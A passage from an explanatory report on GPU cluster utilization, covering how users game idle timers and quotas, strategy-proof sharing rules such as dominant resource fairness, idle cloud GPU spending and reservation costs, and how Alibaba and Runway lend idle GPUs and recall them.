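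Faking utilization with a loop is at least as easy on a GPU if the manager relies on Nvidia's command-line tool. A stricter measure makes cheating harder, but not impossible, because the loop has to keep more of the chip busy. A target based on output, such as training steps completed or requests answered, is harder to fake but also harder to compare between teams that do different work.

Idle timers, which stop a job after a set period of inactivity, invite similar gaming. Katsov, Dillon and Gustafsson (2026), in *Efficient GPU Utilization With Workload Pre-Emption in AMD Resource Manager*, give an example in which AMD's cluster software terminates any job that uses less than 10% of its allocated GPU compute for 15 minutes. They chose 10% so that the timer would ignore pauses for typing and thinking.

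A keep-alive script can defeat a timer like this by running a meaningless calculation every few minutes. If the software averages activity over the whole period, the script needs 90 seconds of full load in every 15 minutes. If a single high reading resets the timer, a few seconds are enough. A user can also submit a placeholder job that only holds GPUs until the real work is ready. Both tricks are simple, so many administrators have probably seen them, but the busy loops at the search company seem to be the closest documented case.

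A script that fakes GPU use tends to produce bursts of identical length at fixed intervals, while using little memory and reading or writing no files. Real training loads data and saves checkpoints. Regular bursts alone are weak evidence, though, because legitimate work can produce them too. Sheinberg and colleagues' 16-GPU job at Princeton paused at regular intervals while working normally, and a live service may get automatic test requests every minute. Administrators should also check network and disk traffic, and then ask the owner.

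If the monitor checks more signals, users can fake those too, so it may be better to give them less reason to cheat. By default, AMD's software terminates an idle job only when another job is waiting for GPUs. Users therefore don't need to fake activity while the cluster has room, but they still have a reason to when it is full.

### Quota that disappears if nobody uses it

Some rules reward consumption directly. *Sharing research compute*, an unsigned and undated note on running research clusters, describes how teams inflate their usage when managers base future quotas on current use. A team that needs only part of its quota fills the rest with a low-value hyperparameter sweep, which trains the same model many times with slightly different settings. The note also reports that Google occasionally held "utilization code yellow" drives, in which program managers encouraged people to use more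 compute until they had filled their allocations.

The note gives no figures for how often this happened or how much compute it wasted. Some of this is also hard to call gaming, because during the drives users were doing what managers asked, and the waste came from the target.

A team that runs unneeded jobs to use up its allocation before it expires should show a jump in use near the end of each period. Suppose a team has 10,000 GPU-hours for a 30-day month and has used 6,000 by day 25, or 240 a day. To finish its allocation, it has to use 800 a day for the last five days. A paper deadline can cause the same jump, but it is unlikely to fall at the end of every month. It also helps to check whether anyone opened the results.

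The note suggests rewarding teams that stay under a hard limit, as Google did with air travel, where employees who spent less than their maximum earned points towards later upgrades. The note gives no example of anyone trying this with compute. Managers could also let teams carry unused hours forward, though teams might then save them all for the same deadline.

### Rankings of employees by AI use

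In 2026, a leaderboard at Uber similarly rewarded consumption, but of paid AI services instead of cluster hours. Uber encouraged employees to use AI tools as much as possible and ranked software engineers by how much they used them, according to *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 that summarises a Fortune report from August. Uber's chief technology officer said the company used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. The article calls this heavy use "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill.

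Uber ranked engineers by consumption and then overspent, but that doesn't show how much of the use was pointless. Engineers may have found the tools valuable, and the budget may have been too small for honest use. To find out, Uber would have to compare each engineer's spending with the resulting work, before and after the leaderboard.

The article recommends that companies measure the cost of each completed task, including GPUs and paid services. That would remove the reward for waste, but ranking people by cost per task would favour those who pick easy tasks.

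### Rules under which a false request doesn't help

Some of these tactics depend on misstating what a job needs, and a well-chosen sharing rule can make that pointless. Ghodsi and colleagues call a rule strategy-proof if users can't increase their allocations by lying about their demands.

Max-min fairness is a simple rule that gives every user an equal share of a resource and divides whatever some users don't need among the others. If two teams that each need 60 GPUs share 100, each gets 50. A team that claims to need 90 still gets 50, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If the administrator instead divided the GPUs in proportion to requests, the team would get more by exaggerating.

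Jobs also need processors and memory, and when a scheduler allocates several resources, the obvious rules can again reward users for lying about their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a scheduler that tries to maximise utilization on a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB of memory. Two users each need one processor and 2 GB per task. If one of them claims to need two processors per task, her tasks appear to fill the cluster better, so the scheduler prefers them. The extra processors sit idle while the cluster looks full. This is a risk for operators who are judged on the allocation ratio.

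Under dominant resource fairness (DRF), a user's dominant share is the largest fraction they hold of any one resource. Whenever capacity is free, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

In the standard example, a cluster has nine processors and 18 GB of memory. One user, here called Ana, needs one processor and 4 GB per task. Another, Ben, needs three processors and 1 GB. Each of Ana's tasks takes 22% of the memory, and each of Ben's takes 33% of the processors. Starting with Ana, the scheduler runs one task for each of them, which puts her at 22% and him at 33%. It then starts another task for Ana (44%), one for Ben (67%) and one more for Ana (67%). All nine processors are then in use, with Ana running three tasks and Ben running two.

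The table shows what Ana would get if she lied while Ben told the truth. The model allows fractions of a task.

| Ana's claim per task | What she receives | Tasks she can really run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 5 GB | 2.57 processors, 12.86 GB | 2.57 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 3 GB | 3.6 processors, 10.8 GB | 2.7 |

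If a user overstates how much memory her tasks need, each task appears to use more of her share, so she gets fewer of them. If she overstates her processor needs, she receives some processors she can't use and too little memory to go with them. If she understates her memory needs, she gets more processors but less of the memory that limits her.

Other reasonable rules can reward users for overstating their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues compare DRF with a market in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and trades. In that market, if Ben claims 2 GB per task when he needs only 1 GB, his share of the processors rises from 55% to 60%, and he can run about 10% more work. The market uses the cluster more fully when everyone is honest, so an operator who chooses DRF gives up some utilization to remove the reward for lying.

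GPUs will be the dominant resource for most jobs on a GPU cluster, so Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) will divide them almost equally. DRF protects only against users misstating what a task needs. It doesn't stop a user from running worthless work, though that work would count towards her share and leave less for her real jobs. It doesn't stop a team from opening a second account to get a second share.

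### Demand that changes over time

DRF and max-min fairness compute shares from current demand, without counting past usage. If teams A and B share eight GPUs equally, and on Monday A wants all eight while B wants none, A gets eight. On Tuesday, both want eight, and each gets four. Over the two days, A gets 12 GPU-days and B gets four, although they are entitled to equal shares.

The rule is still strategy-proof at each moment, because B could not have got more on Tuesday by lying that day. But B got nothing for giving up its GPUs on Monday. If released GPUs are slow to come back, B would do better to run a placeholder job on its four GPUs through Monday, and the rule does nothing to discourage this.

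Karma, a method that Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues published in 2023, uses credits to track past sharing. Users earn credits when others borrow the capacity they give up, and spend credits when they borrow. When there isn't enough capacity for everyone, users with more credits get priority.

In the example, suppose each team has a guaranteed two GPUs, the other four go to whoever has more credits, and both teams start with the same balance. On Monday, A borrows heavily, so its balance falls and B's rises. On Tuesday, B gets its two guaranteed GPUs and the other four, for six in total, and A gets two. Over the two days, A has now used ten and B six, which is closer to equal than before. A placeholder job on Monday would have kept B from earning the credits that put it first on Tuesday.

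The paper proves guarantees about efficiency, fairness and strategy-proofness when demand changes, and it tests the method on production workloads. However, the method has to move capacity between users as their demand changes, which is harder with GPUs than with CPUs or memory because preemption disrupts GPU jobs more. Fairshare scheduling, which many clusters already have, accounts for past use more roughly.

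### How common gaming is

For most of these moves, nobody has published a rate.

| Move | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | Innocent behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map work in reduce slots | Ghodsi and colleagues | Anecdote | A job whose reduce step really is long |
| Padded time limits | Tsafrir and colleagues; Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues | Measurement and experiment | A user who can't predict the run time |
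| Everything at high priority | Li and colleagues | Measurement of labels, not motives | A developer with unsaved work |
| Busy loops to reach a target | Ghodsi and colleagues | Anecdote | An inefficient program |
| Keep-alive scripts and placeholder jobs | None | Plausible but undocumented | A service receiving test requests, or a job waiting for data |
| Filling quota before it is lost | *Sharing research compute* | Anecdote | A team with a deadline |
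| Extra AI use to climb a ranking | 机器之心, relaying Fortune | Second-hand news report | An engineer who finds the tools useful |

Surveys don't establish how many users cheat. Schlagkamp, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2016) gave a 53-item questionnaire on working habits to users of computer clusters at TU Dortmund University, and 23 people answered. That is far too few for an estimate, and people may not admit to cheating. Larger surveys tend to cover idle capacity rather than conduct. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 385 people at organisations with at least 100 employees between July and September 2026. According to 机器之心, 79% said their GPUs sat idle at least half the time, but that figure doesn't explain why.

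An operator could estimate what share of jobs on its cluster use keep-alive scripts or busy loops by having two people read the code and logs of a random sample, as Gao and colleagues did for inefficient jobs at Microsoft. If they found none in 100 jobs, the true rate would probably be below 3%. The sample should include jobs with high utilization, because a busy loop that works raises utilization.

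## Idle instances and reservations in cloud accounts

When a team leaves GPUs idle on its company's own cluster, it mostly hurts colleagues waiting in the queue. In a cloud account, the company pays rent for every idle hour, and the people waiting for the same chips usually work for other companies. The provider earns its fee on reserved servers even when they are idle, so it has little reason to ask for them back, and the company's bill is the main check on idle capacity.

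### How idle hours get onto the bill

Some waste comes from renting servers that are too large for the job. If a provider rents H100s only in servers of eight and a team needs three, the team pays for five it doesn't need.

Cloud clusters can also grow without anyone deciding to rent more servers. An autoscaler is software that adds a server when waiting jobs don't fit on the existing ones. As Cast AI's *Kubernetes optimization report* (2026) explains, autoscalers add servers based on what jobs request, regardless of what they use. If ten copies of a service each request a GPU but use only a tenth of it, the autoscaler will rent ten GPUs. Teams also copy inflated requests into new services through shared templates.

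A forgotten machine costs money until somebody stops it. On a shared cluster, colleagues waiting in the queue have a reason to complain about it, but in a cloud account that is still under its limit, it may go unnoticed until someone checks the invoice. In TechRadar's *Uncovering the operational blind spots driving GPU overspend*, an executive at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes "zombie" processes that still hold GPUs because nobody has shut them down, and jobs that reserve several GPUs but do most of their work on CPUs.

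Live services have idle hours even when someone is managing them. ALLEN Digital, an online learning company, ran its models on GPU servers around the clock, although students' questions arrived intermittently. According to Cast AI, whose software the company then adopted, letting models take turns on one GPU saved 20% immediately and 30–40% after more models shared servers. Total savings later passed 70%, but by then the company had also moved to smaller servers and put half of its production work on cheaper, interruptible ones. The 30–40% figure therefore better indicates what the idle replicas had cost.

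Companies also keep unused capacity reservations. A team that cancels one may not get the servers back, and it usually can't see how many other customers want them. Under the hold-or-release calculation, keeping the reservation can be sensible as long as the team still expects to need the servers. Problems often arise after the project ends, when nobody cancels the reservation.

Spending commitments can go unused too. An engineer at the social media company ShareChat told Cast AI that ShareChat had wasted up to 35% of the resources it paid for under some of its commitments. Those commitments may still have saved money. A company that commits to 100 servers at a 50% discount pays what 50 would cost on demand, so it saves money even if it uses only 65.

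Teams also request quota increases before they need them. This is mostly harmless, because unused cloud quota ties up no machines, but a higher limit allows larger accidents. If a team has raised its limit from two servers to 50, a faulty script that keeps starting servers can start 50 instead of two.

### What Cast AI measured

The best-known figure for idle cloud GPUs is Cast AI's 5% average utilization, which comes from clusters that its customers rent from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Cast AI measured GPU use between January 2025 and April 2026, before these customers turned on its automation. The report's figures for processors and memory come from the same 23,000 or so clusters, so the number with GPUs is probably smaller.

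These figures were measured directly on production clusters, so they are better evidence than estimates. But the organisations in the sample later used Cast AI's software for cutting waste, and companies that buy such software probably have more waste than average. Cast AI also uses the 5% figure as its main argument for the product. The sample excludes GPUs that companies own and run themselves.

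Cast AI describes the 5% as an average across clusters, and a different averaging method could change the figure a great deal. If each cluster counts equally, small idle clusters can outweigh large busy ones. Suppose nine clusters have eight GPUs each and run at 2%, while a tenth has 136 GPUs and runs at 49%. The average across the ten clusters is 6.7%, but the average across their 208 GPUs is 33%.

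The tenth cluster in that example has the size and utilization of a real cluster of 136 H200s, which sustained 49% and which Cast AI presents as its example of good practice. Cast AI says the same organisation reached only 30% on its H100s. Even a well-run cluster is unlikely to show utilization near 100%.

Cast AI also found that utilization varies widely within a day and differs between weekdays and weekends, and concludes that companies size their clusters for peak demand. Part of the gap between 5% and 100% utilization is therefore headroom, which may or may not be excessive.

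A second example in the same report shows how much capacity a company might give back. One production cluster rented about 100 GPUs, one for each GPU that its jobs requested. After it started sharing GPUs, it handled the same workload, which was still growing, with 25 to 75 GPUs. The saving is large but much smaller than the 95% a reader might infer from the headline figure, and Cast AI presumably chose a cluster where sharing worked well.

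Cast AI writes that this cluster's "GPU utilization" rose from around 100% to 200–300%. A GPU can't be more than fully busy, so here the term must mean the number of GPUs that jobs requested divided by the number rented. Anyone comparing a cluster with the 5% should check that their own dashboard doesn't show this ratio.

TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, by a staff member at io.net, which rents out GPU capacity, treats an average utilization of 5% as if it meant that 95% of GPUs were idle. A hundred GPUs could average 5% because five run at full capacity and 95 do nothing, or because all 100 are lightly loaded with live services. In the first case, the company could return the idle GPUs immediately, but in the second, it would have to find a way for services to share GPUs before it could return any.

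### What companies report about themselves

VentureBeat, the other widely quoted source, combined three monthly surveys to get its 79% figure for GPUs that sit idle at least half the time. According to 机器之心, the monthly figure stayed between 77% and 81%.

VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) gives the September results, from a survey of 102 qualified respondents, some of them consultants who answered for organisations they serve. Among those whose organisations run AI in production, 81% said the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August. The one-point change is not meaningful, because the margin of error would be about eight points either way even if all 102 had answered that question and were a random sample.

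Respondents estimated the idle time themselves, and many may not have had measurements to base their estimates on. Only 22% said their organisation rigorously tracks the return on its AI infrastructure, and 37% said it can't yet quantify that return. These questions were about financial return, not GPU monitoring, but respondents who don't know the return on their GPUs may also not know how often the GPUs are idle.

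VentureBeat's survey and Cast AI's measurements cover different things, though their results appear to agree. A GPU that answers a small request every second might average 5% utilization without ever being idle for long. A GPU that trains at full load from nine to five would average 33% over 24 hours and sit idle for the other 16. The survey's respondents would probably call the second GPU idle most of the time and might not mention the first.

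机器之心 points out an apparent contradiction in the results. Of the companies whose GPUs are idle at least half the time, 70% plan to add, expand or replace an AI computing platform within 12 months. These plans don't look like hoarding, because 90% of them are considering public clouds and companies that sell access to their models, and only 8% are considering larger clusters of their own. Business teams often want the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which don't run on a customer's own GPUs. A company can therefore have idle GPUs and a growing AI bill even if it never asked for more GPUs than it thought it needed.

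机器之心 attributes the idle GPUs to panic buying during earlier shortages, when companies secured chips without the projects or engineers to keep them in use. This is plausible, but the figures it gives cover idle time and buying plans, not why companies bought their GPUs.

### Against independent measurements

The closest independent measurements come from clusters that organisations run for themselves. On Alibaba's ASI cluster, jobs that answer live requests had a median utilization of 6%, close to Cast AI's average of 5%. Princeton's research cluster averaged 29%. If Cast AI's customers mostly use their GPUs to serve live requests, their 5% average is believable and isn't evidence that they manage GPUs worse than Alibaba does.

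That comparison supports the claim that the GPUs in many cloud clusters do little computing on average. Neither Cast AI's readings nor VentureBeat's percentages show how much of the idle capacity is hoarded, because they don't distinguish a team that holds on to GPUs for fear of losing access from one that forgot to turn a server off.

### Processors and memory

Long before GPUs became scarce, teams requested more capacity on ordinary servers than they needed, as Google's engineers reported about Borg in 2015. Cast AI's newer figures suggest that teams still do this in the cloud. In 2025, the clusters it analyzed used 8% of their processor capacity, down from 10% a year earlier, and 20% of their memory, down from 23%.

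The used share fell by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, while the unused share rose only from 90% to 92%. Cast AI incorrectly describes this as a one-fifth increase in waste. A change in the sample may also explain part of the trend. Cast AI measures clusters before its automation is turned on, so customers who keep using it drop out of the sample, and each year's figures probably come largely from different companies.

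According to the report, overprovisioning, the gap between the capacity a company rents and the capacity its jobs request, also rose from 40% to 69% in a year for processors and is 79% for memory. How much padded requests contribute to idle capacity depends on what total these percentages are based on.

| Of every 100 units rented | Requested, if the gap is a share of rented capacity | Requested, if the gap is a share of requests | Used |
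|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 31 | 59 | 8 |
| Memory | 21 | 56 | 20 |

The second reading is more likely, because the first implies that jobs use nearly all the memory they request, while Cast AI itself reports that teams pad their memory requests to avoid crashes. On the second reading, about half of the rented processor capacity is lost because jobs request more than they use, and another 41% because the company rents servers that no job has requested. Trimming requests would help with the first loss, but someone also has to shut down the servers that are no longer needed.

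An idle processor core costs cents an hour and an idle GPU costs dollars, so low processor utilization used to matter much less to most companies, though that may be changing. Stevens (2026), in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, reports from an AWS conference in December that shortages have spread from GPUs to processors and memory. His source is an executive at ScaleOps, which sells software for managing computing capacity.

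### Prices and supply in 2026

Laurent Gil, Cast AI's president, writes that AWS's 15% price rise for H200 Capacity Blocks in January 2026 broke a pattern of falling prices that had lasted since EC2 opened in 2006. The wider rental market did not follow at first. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, rents for most of Nvidia's AI chips fell during the first quarter, with the H100 and the newer B200 dropping to about 23% below their January level.

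Rents began to recover in April and May. H100 rents started to climb in early May. H200 rents jumped at the end of May, fell back by about a quarter, and then rose again into October. The data come from Ornn Data via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

By October, rents had risen much more than AWS's 15%, though accounts of the same data differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, while the Russian article gives 143%, 111% and 54%. The Russian article's figures range from 9%, for the old A100, to 143%. Asianet Newsable gives the same two numbers for how far rents stood above the level that normal depreciation would predict, so the Russian article may have mixed up the two comparisons.

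These increases help explain why a team might regret giving up a GPU. Suppose a team had an H200 at January's rent, fixed by contract, and no work for it until October, when rents were about two and a half times as high. Keeping it idle would have cost nine months' rent. The team would then have saved one and a half times January's rent each month from October, so it would have come out ahead after six months of use. A team that needed the GPU only for a short project in the autumn would have lost money by keeping it.

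*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports late-November rental prices of $9.52 per GPU-hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, a more expensive model from the same generation. B200, H100 and H200 prices rose that week, while the B300's fell.

The supply of cloud GPUs depends on electricity as well as chips. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 servers in August and about $3 billion worth every month after that. Some of the equipment went into warehouses because the data centres did not yet have power for it. In contrast, a customer's idle reserved server already has power, so another customer could use it as soon as the holder gave it up.

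In Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*, John Lovelock, chief forecaster at the research firm Gartner, says the industry has more compute capacity than demand and gives away much of it in free products. His main argument is that revenue won't cover the cost of building data centres, which could be true even while customers struggle to rent a particular chip. Still, if he is right about capacity, rents should eventually fall, and teams that keep GPUs for fear of a shortage will have overpaid.

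### A bill for 16 reserved GPUs

Suppose a team reserves 16 H100s for a month of 730 hours and uses them for 20% of that time. The cost depends on which price it uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 per GPU-hour for 12–18 October, a preliminary figure from 36 listings by 34 providers. It also reports an index of actual transactions at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, which stood at $2.74. The advertised rate is the better starting point for a team that rents without negotiating.

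The reservation covers 16 × 730 = 11,680 GPU-hours and costs $41,230 at the advertised rate. Only 2,336 of those hours are active, so each active GPU-hour costs $17.65, five times the advertised rate.

| Share of hours active | Cost per active GPU-hour at $3.53 | Cost per active GPU-hour at $2.74 | Monthly cost of the idle hours at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $17.65 | $13.70 | $32,984 |
| 50% | $7.06 | $5.48 | $20,615 |
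| 80% | $4.41 | $3.43 | $8,246 |

The team could instead pay $8,246 to rent the GPUs on demand, only when it has work for them. A provider that bills reservations at its ordinary rate, as AWS does, therefore charges the team $32,984 a month for the assurance that the GPUs will be available.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how often an on-demand request would fail and how much each failure would cost. A reservation pays for itself if

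(1 − a) × G × H × r < q × N × L.

The left side is the cost of the idle hours, where a is the active share, G the number of GPUs, H the hours in the month and r the hourly price. On the right, N is the number of times a month the team starts work, q is the chance that no GPUs are available when it does, and L is the average loss each time none are available.

If the team starts work on 20 days a month, the idle hours cost $1,649 for each start. A reservation is then worth having only above these failure rates:

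| Loss each time the team finds no GPUs | Failure rate at which the reservation breaks even |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 82% |
| $4,000 | 41% |
| $10,000 | 16% |
| $30,000 | 5% |

A team whose engineers can do other work for a day will rarely reach these rates, even in a tight market, but a team that would miss a contract deadline might. Few teams know q, but they can easily measure it by logging each request for on-demand servers and whether it failed for lack of capacity. The loss L should reflect how long the wait usually lasts, since a delay of an hour does far less harm than a week without GPUs.

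How the work is spread over the month matters as much as the total. If the team needs its 20 percent of the month, about six days, in one continuous run, it starts work only once a month, and a single failure would have to cost at least $32,984 to justify the reservation. If it knows the dates, it could book the 16 GPUs for a week, which would cost $9,489 at the same hourly rate. AWS offers Capacity Blocks for this purpose, but it prices them separately, and the January increase applied to them.

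The team could also reserve only four GPUs and rent the other 12 when it needs them. That would cut the monthly cost of idle reserved hours from $32,984 to $8,246. It works only if the job can run more slowly on four GPUs while the team looks for the rest.

A discounted long-term commitment doesn't save money if the GPUs are idle 80% of the time. With a discount of d, a commitment costs less than renting on demand only if the active share exceeds 1 − d. AWS's largest advertised Savings Plan discount is 72%, so the team would need to use the GPUs more than 28% of the time to save money. At 20%, it would pay $11,545 a month with the Savings Plan, compared with $8,246 on demand. A Savings Plan also doesn't reserve capacity.

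Discounts for long terms can be much smaller when supply is tight. *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, from the Chinese price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, reports an October quote of 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, compared with 87,000 yuan on a one-year lease in a different region. The difference of 3,000 yuan a month adds up to 180,000 over five years, or about two months' rent. If the customer stopped needing the server more than about two months before the lease ended, the rent for the unused time would exceed the savings. A fixed price is worth more if rents keep rising, but the customer would take the risk for five years that they won't.

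Providers also sell interruptible servers, which AWS calls Spot Instances, at a lower price but can take them back at short notice. Cast AI found that fewer than 2% of its clusters' GPUs ran on them, largely because providers had none to offer for most GPU models. Interruptible servers with the T4, an old, low-end chip, became easier to get in early 2026, but how long they lasted varied by region. In one AWS region in Europe, more than 90% of them ran for a full day without interruption, while in two other regions fewer than 20% did. Gil doubts that the improvement will extend to the H100 and H200.

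For the team with 16 H100s, interruptible servers might therefore be no easier to find than on-demand ones. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US prices for on-demand and interruptible rental of four Nvidia models, including the H100, which provides a better reference for comparing the two.

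## Lending idle capacity out and taking it back

Operators of shared clusters lend out idle quota and reservations, letting others run jobs on the GPUs until the owner needs them back. Interruptible cloud servers work in a similar way. Owners keep their full entitlement, so a manager can put idle GPUs to use without first deciding whether anyone is hoarding them. How well this works depends mostly on what happens when the owner takes the GPUs back.

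### What one recall costs

Suppose a team lends 40 GPUs at ten in the evening and recalls them at eight the next morning. The borrower gets 400 GPU-hours. If its job saves its state once an hour, it has on average half an hour of unsaved work on each GPU when the recall comes, so it loses 20 GPU-hours, or 5% of the loan. In general,

lost GPU-hours = R × G × c ÷ 2,

where R is the number of recalls, G the number of GPUs and c the hours between saves. The formula works only if the borrower usually keeps the GPUs for much longer than c.

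The owner also loses money if the GPUs come back late. If the handover takes half an hour and each day of delay costs the owner $4,000, as in the earlier hold-or-release example, the recall costs the owner about $83. The borrower keeps 380 GPU-hours of work, worth $1,140 at $3 an hour. The organisation gains about $1,000 overall, but the borrower gets all of the benefit and the owner loses about $83.

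### Low-priority jobs at Alibaba

Alibaba's system for running low-priority jobs on its ASI cluster is called SpotGPU. It uses GPUs that no high-priority job has claimed, as well as GPUs that owners lend through the "Standby" option. As Li and colleagues describe it, a Standby loan works as follows:

1. The owner labels a high-priority task as Standby for a chosen period, in return for a rebate.
2. SpotGPU stops sending requests to the task and replaces its main program with a command that does nothing. This frees the processors and GPUs but leaves the task's container in place.
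3. A low-priority job starts on the GPUs.
4. When the owner wants them back, SpotGPU evicts the borrower, which has up to 60 seconds to shut down.
5. SpotGPU restarts the owner's original program in the container.

Because the container stays in place, the owner doesn't have to queue for a server or download the software again. Evictions take 13 seconds on average, 95% finish within 48 seconds, and SpotGPU has to kill fewer than 5% of borrowers by force. These times don't include loading the owner's model, which can take minutes if the model is large.

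Borrowers used 90% of the GPU-hours that owners offered through Standby.

When a new high-priority job arrives, the scheduler looks for free GPUs first. If it finds none, it compares how much unsaved work would be lost by preempting tasks on each server. Suppose the job needs four GPUs. One server is running two tasks, each on two GPUs, that would lose 0.5 and 1 GPU-hours, for a total of 1.5. Another is running a four-GPU task that saved its state 15 minutes ago and would lose 1 GPU-hour, so the scheduler picks that server.

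The scheduler also tries to avoid evicting long-running borrowers. It puts new low-priority tasks on the servers with the fewest past evictions and new high-priority tasks on the servers with the most. Li and colleagues compared this scheduler with a version that ignored past evictions and chose at random which tasks to evict. Low-priority jobs finished in 24% less time under the full version, and high-priority jobs ran equally well under both.

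The 68% allocation ratio covers only the high-priority jobs in the same trace that yielded the 93%, so the rise is not a before-and-after comparison. Without SpotGPU, some of the low-priority work would probably have run anyway, at high priority or under a simpler scheduler.

Little of the 25-point difference can have come from owners lending their GPUs, because standby loans probably covered only about 6% of the fleet even at their midnight peak. Most of the gain came from filling GPUs that no high-priority job held.

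### Lending less before the busy hours

How often borrowers are interrupted matters as much as how quickly they have to leave. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied another production cluster, with 10,365 GPUs, in October 2024. Several of the Alibaba engineers who worked on SpotGPU also worked on this study. The average eviction rate for low-priority tasks was 49.5%, rising as high as 93.53% between 10:00 and 12:00 and falling to 2.31% in quiet hours.

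The cause was a fixed limit on how many GPUs low-priority jobs could use. In busy periods, the operator lent 41.2% more than it should have, and 68.3% of evictions happened when high-priority tasks claimed their reserved quota.

GFS replaces the fixed limit with a forecast of high-priority demand, based on past use. It makes a separate forecast for each department because their patterns differ. One department's demand fell by 35.7% at weekends, while another's had no weekly pattern. The forecast gives probabilities for different levels of demand, so an operator can choose how much risk to take. If a cluster has 1,000 GPUs and high-priority demand has a 90% chance of staying below 800 for the next few hours, an operator who accepts the 10% risk can lend 200. GFS then adjusts the limit according to recent evictions and waiting times. When it has to evict, it chooses the tasks that would lose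 the least.

In production, GFS cut the eviction rate by 33.0% and low-priority jobs' waiting time by 44.1%, and raised the allocation ratio by 14.5%. If the cut in evictions applies evenly to the October average, about a third of low-priority tasks would still be evicted. Duan and colleagues put the benefit at $459,715 a month for a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, which is at most $46 per GPU per month, less than a day's rent for an H100.

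### Borrowed quota at Runway

Runway, which trains video-generation models, lends quota between teams with Kueue, the Kubernetes job queue (Kafonek and Dorsey, *No Idle GPUs*, 2026). Each team or project has a reserved queue with a fixed number of GPUs. A shared default queue has a small quota and borrows whatever the reserved queues aren't using. Reserved queues can't borrow, but they can always take back their own quota.

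In one example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs and are using 64, 24 and none. The default queue can borrow the 64 idle GPUs. If the first team then submits a job that needs its remaining 16, Kueue stops enough jobs in the default queue to free them.

Among jobs of equal priority, Kueue stops the newest first, which is simpler than Alibaba's rule but can waste more work. For example, it would stop a job that started 50 minutes ago and has never saved its state, losing 50 minutes of work, rather than one that has run for three days and would lose only the five minutes since its last save.

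Kafonek and Dorsey write that this arrangement raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points. They don't give the earlier figure or say how they measured utilization, so the gain could be in allocation, compute use, or something between the two. They also say Runway's utilization is about twice industry norms. That comparison means little because published figures for other clusters range from 5% to over 50%.

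At Runway, an owner's job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start after a recall begins, much longer than Alibaba's 13-second evictions would suggest. This is because borrowers get time to shut down, the software that manages groups of servers takes each group apart in stages, and one recall can set off others. For the 40 GPUs in the example, the delay adds another 13 to 20 GPU-hours in which no work gets done.

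The most confusing failures came from a mismatch between quota and machines. Kueue counts quota, but another scheduler has to find servers for the job. If administrators promise more GPUs than the cluster has, or system programs use GPUs that Kueue doesn't count, Kueue can admit a job that has nowhere to run. The owner then has its quota back but still can't get GPUs. Runway now automatically blocks any configuration change that would raise total reservations above the cluster's fixed capacity. Kafonek and Dorsey credit this check with preventing more incidents than any other.

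When a manager cuts a team's oversized quota, Kueue doesn't stop jobs that are already running. The cut takes effect only as new jobs arrive.

### Moving GPUs between clusters overnight

Runway also lends its customer-facing GPUs to researchers at night. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that customer demand peaks at around 9 a.m. Eastern time and is lowest at around 8 p.m., when it can be less than half the peak.

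Customer services and research run on separate clusters, so that a runaway research job can't take down the service and engineers can test new drivers without exposing customers. To lend a server, Runway therefore has to empty it, remove it from one cluster and rebuild it in the other, which takes 20 to 60 minutes. A server that moves out and back loses 40 to 120 minutes, or 7–20% of a ten-hour night. For 40 GPUs, that is 27 to 80 GPU-hours, which is more than the 20 the borrower loses in the recall.

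Because moves are slow, Runway schedules them in advance. A program divides the week into five periods, including the weekday morning peak, and sets the number of servers for each. It uses the past seven days of customer requests and adds GPUs one at a time to whichever model's queue is closest to missing its target, until 98% of requests in every queue would meet the target. Staff can add a margin for a known event, such as 10% for a product launch.

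Dorsey and Kafonek's calculation also shows how much spare capacity a live service needs. Random bursts in demand grow with the square root of the average load, so a small service needs proportionally more headroom. As a rough rule, a service needs enough GPUs for its average load plus the square root of that load. A service that uses four GPUs on average should have six, which will be 67% busy, while one that uses 400 should have 420, which will be 95% busy. A small team with a third of its GPUs idle may therefore have sized its service correctly.

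Only interruptible research jobs can run on the movable servers, while teams' reserved quota stays on servers that never move. When the morning transfer is due, the program stops any research jobs still running on the movable servers, so a long training run can't hold up the customer service.

Dorsey and Kafonek write that this has no tradeoff, since production uses fewer GPUs and customers wait less. They give no figures for either, and the interruption is a drawback for researchers whose jobs are stopped. A schedule based on the past week could also leave the service short of capacity after a sudden rise in demand, since more servers would take up to an hour to arrive.

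### Idle timers

Lending through quotas doesn't help when a job is already holding the GPUs. An idle timer can free them without the holder's agreement.

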